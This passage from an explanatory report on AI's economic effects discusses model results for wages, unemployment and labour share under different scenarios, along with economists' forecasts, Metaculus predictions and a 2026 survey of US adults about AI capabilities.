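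The interest-rate argument supports taking the first column seriously. In the main version, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Households with the preferences in the earlier example would demand a return of about 16 percent if they expected consumption to grow by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their model does not link the return to growth, and that adding the link could raise the return substantially. Capital would then be scarcer than in the main version, and both wages and the labour share would probably be lower.

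The result of the wage test depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the main version, half of the gap between cognitive pay and the level that would clear the market closes each year. Cognitive pay ends up 11.5 percent below where it would be without AI, or about 6 percent below its level in mid-2026. If pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42 percent below where it would be without AI, and unemployment would be 3 percent instead of 12.

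Most workers in the model have cognitive jobs, and everyone starts with the same wage, so the median worker would earn roughly 39 percent less than in 2026. That fall would meet the wage test if it lasted five years. Yet the average wage would be 1.6 percent above its path without AI, because pay in other jobs would rise by 70 percent. A test based on average pay would therefore miss the fall in the median wage. In the main version of the model, the loss is mostly through unemployment, which only labour income per adult would reflect.

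AI can leave workers worse off even when growth is far below the threshold of any growth test. Korinek and colleagues describe a case with the substantial scenario's capabilities, in which AI nearly always works alone, no new tasks appear and capital is hard to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is about 7 percent lower. The labour share is about 52 percent, still far from the threshold. This outcome meets none of the tests, although compensating cognitive workers would take nearly all of the extra output.

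### What economists and forecasters expect

Economists' published forecasts cover all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues match the modest scenario to estimates by Daron Acemoglu and the OECD. They match the substantial one to 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies, such as the Goldman Sachs economists' forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year. They compare the extreme scenario with studies that assume AGI, including Korinek and Suh's.

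*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to assumptions about capability. AI researchers mostly expect AGI, while most economists do not, and the low estimates are based only on what recent models such as GPT-4 could do. On this account, economic data alone cannot settle the dispute, because much of it is about what AI will be able to do.

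Differences in AI capability only partly explain the gap between growth estimates. RAND assumes that AI can replace workers completely, yet its estimate of the upper bound on the benefits is 3.8 extra percentage points of growth a year. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI has changed less than a third of people's work, but growth is 13 points higher. Part of the difference is that the 13-point figure is for a single year in the middle of rapid adoption.

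According to O'Neill and colleagues, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus in 2020 was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062. By April 2026 the median date was 2032. This forecast is about capability, so it could come true without the economy passing any of the tests in the table.

The largest recent survey also asked about AI rather than about growth. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult put five questions to 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues:

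- When will AI be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional?
- For what share of the tasks that AI can do will people actually use it at work in 2030?
- How long will a task that suits AI take with it, compared with without it?
- Will AI do the work alone or alongside a person?
- How long will a worker displaced by AI need to find a job in a new occupation?

The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. Fifty-two percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40 percent thought it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on tasks that suit it.

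Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030 and a labour share of 57 percent, close to the substantial scenario. These figures were calculated from people's views about AI, and the respondents might have given quite different answers if asked about growth directly. The results include only the 3,259 people, fewer than a third, who answered all five questions.

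The economy implied by the median respondent's answers would fail every test in the scoring table. But a quarter of the included respondents gave answers that implied growth of about 10 percent or more, at least twice the 1999 rate.
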